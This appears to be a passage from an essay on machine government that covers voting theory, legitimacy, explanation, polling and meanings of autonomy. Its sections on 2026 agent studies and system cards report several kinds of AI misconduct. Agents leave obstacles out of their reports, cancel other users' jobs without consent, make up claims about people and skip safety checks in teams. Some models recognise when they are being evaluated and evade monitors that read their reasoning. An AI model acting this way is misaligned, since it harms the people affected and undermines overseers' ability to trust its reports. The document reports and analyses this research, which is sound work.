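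The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. When there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three modest conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must do the same. Second, the order of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two. Third, no single voter can always get their way. The Borda count breaks the second condition.

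There are ways round the theorem, all with drawbacks. A machine could use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, but it would need a way to compare that strength between people, who would have a reason to exaggerate. Cycles also cannot arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line, such as low, medium and high rents, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Discussion may help bring preferences closer to this pattern. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues found such a shift after organised deliberation.

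A machine cannot simply find out "what the people want" and do it, because the answer sometimes depends on the method of counting, and someone has to choose that method. This does not make democracy pointless or favour people over machines, since parliaments face the same cycles.

### How agents behaved in 2026

Whatever standard citizens chose, they would want evidence that the systems kept to it. Most tests examine one model at a time, but a government would probably run many agents together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether good conduct by one agent carries over to a team of agents running on the same model.

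In their main task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching the 95 per cent goal meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to give up some safety or some savings. Sometimes one agent did all the work. In the standard team, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

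With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Testing a model alone, or even in a team on one task, was a poor guide to how a team would behave on another task.

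Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

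Letting agents talk in a group chat or review each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average over the standard team, though the effect varied across models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy and raised the score by 32 points. In a housing service, one agent might check incomes, another read leases and a third send refusals, each correctly, while none checked how many tenants were losing their homes. An agent responsible for the whole result might catch this.

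The study treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. Most people would probably agree when the alternative is untreated sepsis, but it is still a moral standard that the researchers had to supply. They also tested only Claude models.

Agents may also work for different people who want the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In the scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers competed to get their code into a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of friends ordered meals or booked trips. For each setting, the paper compared one agent acting for everybody with a team of agents that each acted for one person and could exchange messages. The table gives the results for two Claude models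 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one person in each group made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

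The teams failed in different ways. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the meal and travel bookings, Opus 5 judged that more than half of the Claude teams' runs included a made-up claim about a person, but it was one of the two models being judged, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones.

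The remedies that worked were specific to their settings. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate at the clinic to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. In the group bookings, appointing a lead agent to complete the order did no better than trying again. A technical block that stopped an agent from checking out before it had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed.

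The single agent received everyone's requests together, and nobody had told it to put one person first. A government's system might lack that advantage, so these results may not favour one central machine over many agents that each argue for their own tenant. The researchers had also decided how much each job was worth, and a central housing system would have to get that ranking from somewhere.

### Improper actions and missing reports

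Developers' own tests show progress on one kind of misconduct. In a workplace evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as deleted data or a dashboard shared too widely, 89 per cent less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two newer models took even fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

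In two tests, though, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists under "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. For a government, an unreported obstacle could matter more than a clumsy action. If an agent refuses the tenant without mentioning that it could not open the hospital's letter, the official who reads the summary has no reason to recheck the case.

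The tests may also be getting less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading as models improve, similar scores from successive models mean that developers are losing ground. That may be too pessimistic about any single result, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.

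### If the systems were ethical

These findings all concern particular models in particular arrangements, and some of the failures went away when researchers changed the instructions or gave one agent responsibility for the whole task. The findings are a good reason to test a ministry's complete system before using it and to keep testing it afterwards. They cannot rule out that a machine will one day be ethical enough to govern, but even a perfect score on such tests would not show that a machine should govern.

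If future systems understood moral reasons, acted on them reliably and reported their failures honestly, objections based on misconduct would lose most of their force. A tenant might well be treated more fairly than by any human office. But two ethical machines could still disagree, as two decent people can, about whether a flat should go to the family in most danger or the one that had waited longest. Someone would have to choose between the machines or tell them which standard to use.

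An ethical machine might also refuse to rule citizens without their consent, however well it expected to govern. If people have a right to govern themselves, the machine would have to take that right into account.

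## Whether citizens could accept its authority

Legitimacy, which here means the right to rule, is separate from ruling well and from being popular. Suppose a general seizes power and installs a machine that allocates flats better than any ministry ever did. Neither the general nor the machine has a right to govern, even if most tenants come to like the arrangement. An elected government can have that right even when its results are poor and only a fifth of voters support it.

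*Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits* (2020), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that people who write about the ethics of technology mostly ask how well a system works, including whether it is safe and fair, while political philosophers distinguish principles of justice from principles of legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds a concern with legitimacy even in demands that never use the word, such as calls to abolish some automated decision systems or to ensure that only people entitled to power hold it.

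### Where a right to rule could come from

Instrumentalists judge the legitimacy of a decision-making method by its results. On this view, a method that reduces crime and homelessness more than another is more legitimate. Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the ideal result in advance, so they judge the method itself, particularly by whether the people it affects can understand the process and contribute to it. Mixed accounts consider both the results and the method.

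In *The threat of algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher prefers a mixed account, in which both results and procedure matter. If only results mattered, he argues, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. A purely procedural account would let people defend a process that plainly led to bad decisions, as long as it treated everyone with respect and let them take part.

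An instrumentalist ought to accept a fully automated government that produces better results than elected politicians. But citizens would first have to agree on how to measure "better", because two reasonable formulas can rank the same housing policies in opposite orders. A proceduralist might admire the way software treats identical files identically and still ask what role citizens would have. Sætra replies that they would still choose the goals. On a mixed account, a large enough fall in homelessness might make up for some loss of participation, but nobody has a way to compare the two.

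### Danaher's argument from opacity

The American philosopher David Estlund set out an argument for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in order to explain what is wrong with it. In Danaher's version it has four steps:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge a procedure's legitimacy by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know more than others about those outcomes.
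3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, decisions are more likely to be legitimate if authority lies with a knowledgeable elite.

Anyone who judges governments only by their results will find this hard to resist. Estlund objects that knowing the right answer does not give someone the right to rule. People who must obey a decision deserve a justification in terms they can understand and could accept. An elite may be unable to give one, either because its members know more than they can put into words or because the public cannot follow what they say.

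Danaher extends the argument about elites to software. He points out that it is enough for people to defer to a decision-maker on a particular kind of decision because they expect it to know better. The decision-maker need not be wiser in general or stay in charge of everything. A program that only predicts which tenants will fall into arrears could therefore raise the problem, if the ministry follows its predictions because they are more accurate than the staff's.

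Danaher's argument needs only two premises: that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. He distinguishes this problem from the more familiar worry that governments collect data in secret. A ministry could get every tenant's consent to use their data and still decide their cases in a way none of them could follow.

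Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, some of which use software that puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so that very different products end up side by side. The workers know what the system is for but cannot find anything without it. He fears that public decision-making could likewise start with systems that are easy to follow and end with systems that nobody can navigate unaided.

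A ministry might reply that tenants, like the warehouse workers, only need to know roughly what the system does. Danaher thinks people need to know more when the body making the decision can coerce them. They don't need every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors that produce a decision. He sees three obstacles to this. Companies and governments keep many systems secret. When a system learns its own rules from data, even its programmers often cannot tell why it gave a certain answer. And each new program is built on others, so the result may depend on how a dozen of them interact.

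These obstacles hardly affect a published benefit formula with the law printed beside the code. They do affect a learned model that scores tenants' honesty, and they would affect a machine that revised housing policy every month even more. Danaher's argument is therefore a better objection to machine policymaking than to the automatic payment of a fixed grant.

Opacity and lost participation are separate problems, although Danaher treats them together. Better explanations would address only opacity. Researchers may one day be able to explain everything a model does, and citizens could then read exactly why the machine had cut rent support, but they would still have no power to stop it.

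### Why he doubts both resistance and accommodation

If the threat is real, citizens could resist it by blocking or dismantling the systems. Danaher thinks this would be difficult, because the technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. He also thinks it could be morally wrong. Tax authorities are short of staff, and software that finds evasion helps to pay for public services. Automated decisions may also be fairer, if designers can filter out prejudices that officials do not know they have. Giving up these benefits to keep government comprehensible would be a sacrifice, including for some of the people whom officials treat worst.

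The alternative is to keep the systems and find some way for people to remain involved. Danaher considers four:

- People could review the machine's decisions. This fails if the system is too complex to review. If only specialists can review it, they become the elite that worried Estlund.
- Drugs or implants could improve citizens' powers of reasoning. Modest improvements might reduce the gap between experts and everyone else, but they would not let anyone follow a system with billions of data points.
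- Citizens could turn cameras and recorders on the authorities. They would collect more evidence about officials but understand the algorithms no better.
- Each citizen could have an AI assistant, or eventually merge with one. An assistant might explain the state's systems, though its owner would then depend on whoever built it.

Danaher's most hopeful suggestion is to permit by law only systems that a very able person could understand, and to make such understanding common through some form of enhancement. He is not optimistic that the enhancement would arrive in time.

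The fourth option looks more practical than it did in 2016. A tenant with a phone can now photograph a refusal letter, ask a language model what it means and have the model draft an appeal in a minute. This gives ordinary people some of the help that once required a lawyer. The dependence Danaher described remains, because a company trained the model and the tenant cannot easily tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds right. His chess example has also become less encouraging. When he wrote, teams of a person and a computer played the best chess, though the strongest human players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the machine too often. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little.

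### What each proposal assumes about democracy

Danaher mostly discusses systems that people adopt one at a time. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman considers proposals to change representation itself and finds that each rests on a different theory of democracy.

| Proposal | How it would work | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot candidates | Software stands for election against people | A politician's job is simple enough for a chatbot |
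| Personal bots | Each citizen trains a bot, and the bots negotiate laws | Countries elect representatives only because they are too large for everyone to vote on everything |
| Data democracy | A central system infers what people want from their daily behaviour | People's preferences exist before they take part in politics, and their behaviour reveals them |
| The "algocrat" | A machine rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good | Politics can do without human agency |

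A chatbot called Alisa was put forward as a candidate against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built another chatbot politician called SAM. Lechterman objects that politicians also negotiate compromises, manage staff and meet people with problems to report, which the chatbots of the time could not do without supervision. His objection is less decisive now that agents can carry out long tasks, and he allowed that an advanced agent might do the whole job better than most people.

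The physicist César Hidalgo proposed personal bots, which citizens would train to tell lawmakers far more about their preferences than a vote every few years does. But Lechterman doubts that politicians merely process preferences. Good politicians have skills that most citizens lack, and they must compete for everyone's approval. The bots might also favour citizens with the time and education to train them well.

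Data democracy, which the writer Jamie Susskind describes, has a more basic problem. People's purchases and late-night scrolling may show their weaknesses better than their values. Even accurate data would include preferences that rest on ignorance or hatred, and someone would have to decide whether to count them. The method also leaves out public argument, in which people find out whether they still hold their preferences after hearing other people's objections. A landlord who wants faster evictions might reconsider after hearing from a tenant who was in hospital, but no system could have found that new view in the landlord's data beforehand.

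The algocrat is the hardest case because Lechterman stipulates that it is wise. It has read everything in digital form, including the literature on its own likely biases. It knows what citizens want and decides when their wishes should matter. He argues that if it reliably governed better than people could, a consistent instrumentalist would have to consider handing over power a moral obligation.

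Many philosophers defend democracy for another reason: equal political power expresses citizens' equality, while unequal power ranks some above others. Lechterman suspects that this defence may fail too. The algocrat would have no place in human society and no claim to privileges, so obeying it would not make anyone a social inferior. Sparks and Jayaram make a similar argument about software that applies the law. The argument works only if no one controls the machine, because a small group that could rewrite the algocrat's instructions would have the kind of rank that egalitarians object to.

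Some philosophers value democracy because it lets people see their society as their own work. Lechterman calls this an interest in non-alienation and is unsure how much it matters, since many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice. Under the algocrat, citizens could have excellent laws and still not feel that their society was their own. A single voter among thirty million has only a tiny share in authorship, but that share still lets them join a campaign, persuade others and sometimes win, whereas the same campaign would only be more data for the algocrat to use in its decisions.

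### Right ends, right procedures, right people

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives a fuller account of what would justify this kind of power. His main examples are digital platforms, but he means the account to apply to anyone who governs. Power over others needs justification because it threatens their freedom from wrongful interference, their standing as equals, and their ability to shape their society together. Good results protect these only in part, because a ruler who acts well when no rule requires it may stop.

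Those who hold power must therefore use it for justified ends, follow proper procedures, and have a right to hold it. Lazar calls this right "authority" and thinks it comes from the community authorising them through democratic procedures. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists because Facebook decided to create it, so it lacks the authority to govern.

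A fully automated government could pass the first test and fail the other two, but in principle it could pass all three if citizens had authorised it, could hold it to rules and could withdraw their authorisation. Lazar does not think algorithmic power is wrong in itself. He considers it necessary in some places, because platforms shape relations between millions of people and only the platforms' own systems can protect the weak from the strong there. He adds that the stakes in an emergency may justify power that nobody authorised.

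Lazar's most original point is about power that people cannot disobey. In "Pre-Emptopolis", an imaginary online city, software makes forbidden acts such as theft impossible. The city needs no police and no duty to obey the law, but its inhabitants can still ask who gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar argues that philosophers cannot answer that question with theories that treat political authority as a right to coerce people, so they should ask about the right to govern, whether or not governing involves coercion.

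Pre-Emptopolis also shows what people might lose without ordinary law. A law must be public to work, because people can't follow a rule they haven't heard of. People can also choose to break it. Lazar calls publicity and the possibility of resistance "accidental virtues", since lawmakers get them without trying. Tenants who think a rent law is unjust can withhold their rent together and accept the consequences. If software deducts the rent from their wages before they are paid, a rent strike is impossible, and the government may never learn how many would have joined it.

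### What an explanation can and cannot do

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that citizens cannot authorise power they have no way to check. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 special litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. A stranger then orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The stranger may be a constable but cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

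On this view, the government owes explanations mainly to the whole political community, and to the person refused support as one member of it. It must be able to explain any decision when asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but it does not have to explain every decision in advance. For rent support, the ministry would have to show which rule the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar tenants alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised each part of the system. The ministry could show much of this without understanding every number inside a model.

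Patients often prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, and a critic might say that tenants should feel the same about decisions that affect them. Lazar replies that medicine is different because researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. A tenant and a ministry trying to cut its budget do not share such an aim, and many policies have no agreed right answer to test against. The demand for explanations is weaker where all three conditions hold, as they might for software that detects faulty boilers.

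Critics also say that officials cannot explain their own reasoning. Lazar rejects this view as too gloomy. He adds that institutions can show which procedure they followed and what evidence they considered without analysing anyone's motives. If publishing a rule would help fraudsters, the ministry can explain it privately to citizens' representatives.

The type of explanation also matters. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed the result. Suppose the income limit is €1,500 a month for one person and €1,900 for a parent with a child, and the ministry refuses a single tenant who earns €1,520. It could truthfully say that the tenant would have qualified by earning €20 less or by having a child in the household. Neither statement gives the reason for the limits. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that such explanations help people get what they want but give the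 state more power over how they live, because whoever selects the explanation steers them towards a particular change. The danger is greatest when people cannot safely ignore the advice. If a child protection system told parents to move house or enter treatment, they would feel they had to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

Publishing the technical details has a different weakness. Few citizens can read them, so power passes to the experts who can, many of whom work for private companies. Pamuk instead wants governments to justify the whole system, in public language, by standards that people have settled through politics. Her example is an American policy of March 2025. The State Department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government gave the students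 no evidence and did not explain how it was using the tool. If it had published a list of suspicious phrases, students would have known what to delete, but the public still would not have known what the government counted as support, who had chosen that definition or why it was acceptable.

### Voters do not follow the experts either

Few citizens could explain how a central bank sets interest rates or how a ministry forecasts demand for housing. If legitimacy required them to understand such things, no modern state would be legitimate. Their ignorance is also reasonable. Suppose the better of two housing policies is worth €1,000 to a tenant, and the tenant's vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected gain from voting correctly is a hundredth of a cent, too little to justify an evening spent reading about housing.

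*Legitimacy and automated decisions*, an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, applies this point to Danaher's argument. It first argues that the problem is more serious than it appears. Learning how an algorithm works takes time and money, and the people most affected by welfare systems have the least of both. A government that calls its system comprehensible "in principle" is like a city council that holds a public consultation in a place people can reach only by helicopter.

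But the article also questions whether human decision-making is any more transparent. In studies of bail decisions, judges said they had weighed many factors, but their decisions could largely be predicted from the prosecutor's recommendation. The article then gives the example of a queen who judges criminal cases with the help of a sage. The sage never explains her advice, but independent auditors find that it makes the verdicts more accurate, and that the sage alone would do better still. The article argues that if people would accept a wise queen who could not put her own experience into words, they should also accept one who defers to the sage. It concludes that citizens who already understand little about how they are governed may lose little when governments use algorithms, and that governments should ask whether the systems improve social outcomes.

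Danaher anticipated part of this objection. He agrees that people already defer to experts, but he regards this as a compromise to be reduced where possible and fears that data-driven systems will widen the gap in understanding. A further answer is that democratic control does not require citizens to understand everything, as long as somebody independent can. Economists criticise the central bank in public and opposition parties hire their own advisers, so voters who cannot follow the argument can still see that the policy is disputed. If nobody outside the ministry can work out why a system prefers one policy, voters have no informed critic to listen to.

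The story of the queen also proves less than it seems to. Whether a defendant committed a crime is a fact, so auditors can in principle count the sage's mistakes. But they would have to choose a standard before they could count mistakes about whether a flat should go to the family in most danger or the one that had waited longest. And the story begins with a queen whose right to rule is assumed, so the only question it raises is whose advice she should follow.

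Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, raises another objection to Danaher's argument. Volkov argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by such obligations as human rulers are, so Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a new argument. This objection would be serious if no human institution had put the machine in charge. But a parliament that hands housing policy to a machine keeps its own obligations to tenants, who can complain that parliament has broken those obligations by choosing a system it cannot explain.

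### Being judged by someone

A tenant may understand a refusal, and even agree with it, and still feel that nobody listened. According to the argument from recognition, people with a claim want someone to acknowledge it, which means grasping what is at stake for them and treating them as equals who deserve an answer. The German philosopher Axel Honneth, drawing on Hegel, argues that people depend on such recognition for their self-respect. Software can take account of every fact in the tenant's letter, but if there is nobody there to regard the tenant at all, it cannot acknowledge them, even if it writes "we understand how difficult this must be".

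Sparks and Jayaram were troubled that a tenant cannot sensibly resent a program. Officials, in turn, can give tenants recognition, which has practical value too. Pamuk notes that automation removes personal interaction and the chance to speak up for oneself, both of which can protect people against the state. An officer who sees a tenant break down at the counter may ask a question that is not on the form.

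Many officials don't offer this recognition. They send standard letters, and some humiliate the people in front of them. A tenant ashamed of a gambling debt may well prefer to tell a machine. Recognition can also come through the law. Fellow citizens who vote for a right to housing acknowledge the tenant's claim, and a machine that pays on time carries out their decision. For most payments, this is probably enough recognition.

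A tenant who faces losing their home has reason to want a hearing before a person who must look at them and answer, even though some of those people will do it badly. This argument supports a right to such a hearing before a serious refusal, but it does not require a person to make every decision. It also counts somewhat against machine policymaking, because a tenant who loses a vote on housing has had the same vote as everyone else, but has no equivalent when a machine gives their wishes a low weight.

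### What people tell pollsters

Some surveys suggest that many people would accept government by machine. For the best known, *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries in January 2019 how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions" in the running of their country. They used a paid online panel, selected to match each country's population by age and gender. A quarter of respondents were somewhat or totally in favour. Support was highest in the Netherlands, at 43 per cent, and lowest in Portugal, at 19 per cent.

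The eight national results average 29 per cent, and only Portugal's is below 25, but the report does not explain how they combine to give 25 per cent overall. With roughly 300 people in each country, a national figure could easily be five points too high or too low. The university's press release was titled *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, but the question did not mention politicians, so a person who wanted ministers to supervise the AI could have answered in favour.

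In 2021 the university did ask about politicians. According to Lechterman, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some of them with AI, as did 40 per cent of Americans, 31 per cent of Britons and more than 75 per cent of people in China. Replacing some members of parliament is a different proposal from letting a machine run the country, so the European figure does not show that support doubled in two years. Respondents may also have been expressing their opinion of politicians more than their opinion of machines.

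In later rounds, people distinguished between tasks. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reported that in 2024, 79 per cent of Europeans were comfortable with AI helping people find jobs and 65 per cent with AI processing their tax returns, but they were more cautious about letting it decide who qualifies for welfare. According to a press release for the same survey, which India Education Diary republished, 34 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 would trust an AI app to vote for them. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) found that 40 per cent of the public worried about the misuse of AI in elections, compared with 74 per cent of public servants.

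The 2025 round comes closest to the philosophers' thought experiments, because respondents had to suppose that the machine was perfect. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90 per cent of Europeans preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. The question was about work, so the result is only indirect evidence about government. Still, it suggests that better performance alone would not win most people over. That fits the argument from recognition, although the figure does not show why people answered as they did.

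Even 90 per cent approval in a poll would not give a machine the right to rule, because people who tell a pollster they would accept an AI government have not authorised one. They may have thought about the question for only a few seconds, without knowing who would build the system or how anyone could remove it. Their approval also does not justify making people who disagree obey. Acceptance still matters, because a government that few people accept has to rely more on force, and widespread rejection is a sign that it has not given people good enough reasons to obey.

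A referendum after a long public debate would be an actual decision. Voters could perhaps authorise a machine to govern for five years, much as they elect a parliament. They could less easily authorise it permanently, because people who were children at the time would have had no say. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which people must be able to withdraw. Voters would therefore have to guarantee a second referendum, and the machine would have to leave office if it lost.

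## What it means to call a machine autonomous

Before voters authorised a machine to govern for five years, they would want to know how far it would act on its own. Calling it "autonomous" would not tell them much, because engineers, philosophers and lawyers use the word in at least four ways, and a system can be autonomous in one sense but not in another. This matters because people tend to hold an autonomous agent responsible for what it does. A ministry that calls its software autonomous can seem to have passed on the blame for a wrong refusal, although nobody has argued that the software should bear it.

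### Four meanings in one housing office

Suppose a ministry installs a system to decide claims for rent support. A tenant who was in hospital applies late on Monday evening, and a refusal arrives on Tuesday morning.

When engineers call a machine autonomous, they often mean only that it runs without anyone stepping in. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes autonomous systems as ones that carry out core tasks normally requiring human judgement, with no human input or oversight at the time. The housing system fits this description if it weighed the tenant's excuse overnight and no official opened the file. Without the condition about judgement, the description would also fit a program that compares an income with a limit, or even a coffee machine. Autonomy in this sense is independence from human intervention, which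 does not require intelligence.

In a more demanding sense, an autonomous system has freedom over means. The ministry sets the task, and the system works out how to do it, such as which databases to search, whether to write to the hospital, and which claims to take first. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Wheeler builds on three measures that Margaret Boden proposed for this kind of self-control: how far a system's own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far that behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts instead of following a central design, and how far the system can examine and change its own workings. All three are matters of degree. A published benefit formula scores zero on each, while a model that keeps learning from past claims scores fairly high on the first. Freedom over means can go wrong even when the task is harmless. If the ministry tells the system to clear the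 backlog, the system may find that refusing every claim with a missing document is quicker than asking for the document.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant set a much higher standard for autonomy, which he defined as the property of the will "by which it is a law to itself" (quoted in Chiodo, 2021, *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*). An autonomous being, in this sense, acts on principles that it gives itself through reason. Kant thought that without this, human freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up. A housing system with Kantian autonomy would ask whether it could endorse the deadline as a principle, and it might conclude that it could not, even though parliament had enacted the deadline.

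Shared autonomy is the view that a system's autonomy is a division of tasks and responsibility between the operator and the machine. The housing system might collect the documents and approve clear cases, while an official decides on refusals and the ministry sets the rules. Its autonomy is the part of the work people have handed to it. Two ministries could run identical software and give it different amounts of autonomy, so nobody could tell from the code how autonomous it was.

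### Scales of automation

Engineers have tried to measure autonomy with scales. The best known began underwater. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they described ten levels of automation. Applied to the tenant's late claim, the levels look like this:

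| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the official does all the work |
| 2 | Lists every decision open to the official |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one, such as refusal |
| 5 | Sends the refusal if the official approves |
| 6 | Sends it at noon unless the official stops it |
| 7 | Sends it, then tells the official |
| 8 | Sends it, and tells the official only if asked |
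| 9 | Sends it, and decides whether to tell the official |
| 10 | Sends it and ignores the official |

A scale like this is useful for some practical questions. The tenant might care a great deal whether the ministry chose level 6 or level 7, because at level 6 somebody can still stop the letter. Lawyers use a rougher version when they say that a person is "in" the loop (makes the decision), "over" the loop (watches and can intervene) or "out of" the loop (does neither).

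But a single level can leave out most of what matters. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A machine can perform each to a different degree. Suppose two housing offices both work at level 5, so an official must approve every refusal. In one office, the software collects the records and shows the official a summary. In the other, the official telephones the tenant and the software only does the arithmetic. The second official will probably hear about the hospital, while the first may never learn of it. Both have the same power to approve or reject, but the first has much less information to base a decision on.

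*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the American defence department's advisory Defense Science Board, recommended giving up levels of autonomy altogether. It explains that the levels began as a way to describe what a person and a machine are doing at a given moment, but that the armed services had turned them into a series of goals for developers to reach. A mission consists of many functions, some of them running in parallel. People may control one function while a computer controls another, so a system can be at several levels at once. This division of control can also change from hour to hour. A housing system might decide routine claims alone in a normal week and pass everything to officials after a flood.

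The Board also complained that developers who aimed for a higher level concentrated on the machine and neglected its work with people. The resulting systems often performed well in the situations their designers expected and badly elsewhere, and the services had to bring in extra staff to fill the gaps. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a colleague, Kaber, that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens in real workplaces. A government that put "level 5" in a statute would therefore have said little about how its officials would make decisions.

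### Autonomy as a division of work

The Defense Science Board's alternative is the strongest official statement of shared autonomy. The Board advises against treating autonomy as a property of a vehicle in isolation, and counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. The important design choice is which mental tasks to give the computer and which to give the person. The Board found that designers often made this choice without noticing it or considering its consequences for users. It wanted them to make the choice openly, for each phase of a mission and each rank in the chain of command.

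The point about rank also applies to government. An army might let software steer a drone and help a team leader plan routes, but leave the mission's purpose to a commander. Similarly, a state might let software decide the tenant's claim and help a manager allocate staff, but leave the size of the grant to parliament. How autonomous the system is would therefore differ between the housing office and the ministry.

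The Board's claim that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because people supervise every system to some degree, is harder to accept. The Board had a reason to be reassuring, since its task was to help the military use more autonomy and it thought fear of uncontrolled machines was an obstacle. Wood and Rebera describe a weapon that selects and attacks targets beyond the range of its operator's connection, so nobody could stop a mistaken attack once it had begun. People supervise that weapon only in the sense that they designed it, set limits in its software and launched it. If that counts as supervision, the Board's claim is true but uninformative. If supervision means being able to intervene, the claim is false of some possible systems, and a machine government might be one of them.

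Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, reaches a similar view through law. He observes that people who call an AI system autonomous usually mean that it makes decisions without further input from a person, not that it makes them "by itself" in any deep sense. The problem is therefore whether, how and with what safeguards people are transferring their authority to decide, rather than a "mysterious quality" inside the machine. For driverless cars, he thinks the main concern is managing risk. For weapons, it is whether a machine may ever decide to kill. For public decisions such as the one in the tenant's case, it is legitimacy, since a public authority must have a proper process as well as good results.

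Both accounts allow that machines differ in ability. A language model, unlike a pocket calculator, can weigh a tenant's excuse. But a machine's authority need not match its ability. A ministry may let a crude formula refuse claims with no review while a far more capable model only drafts letters for officials to correct. The model is more autonomous on Boden's measures, but the formula is more autonomous on the shared view. For a tenant facing eviction, the shared view captures the more urgent fact, which is that the formula can refuse a claim without review.

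### Must a truly autonomous machine be ethical?

If Kantian autonomy were possible in a machine, it might be reassuring. The business ethicists Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that people fear autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence. Their argument has four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
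2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Therefore, an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

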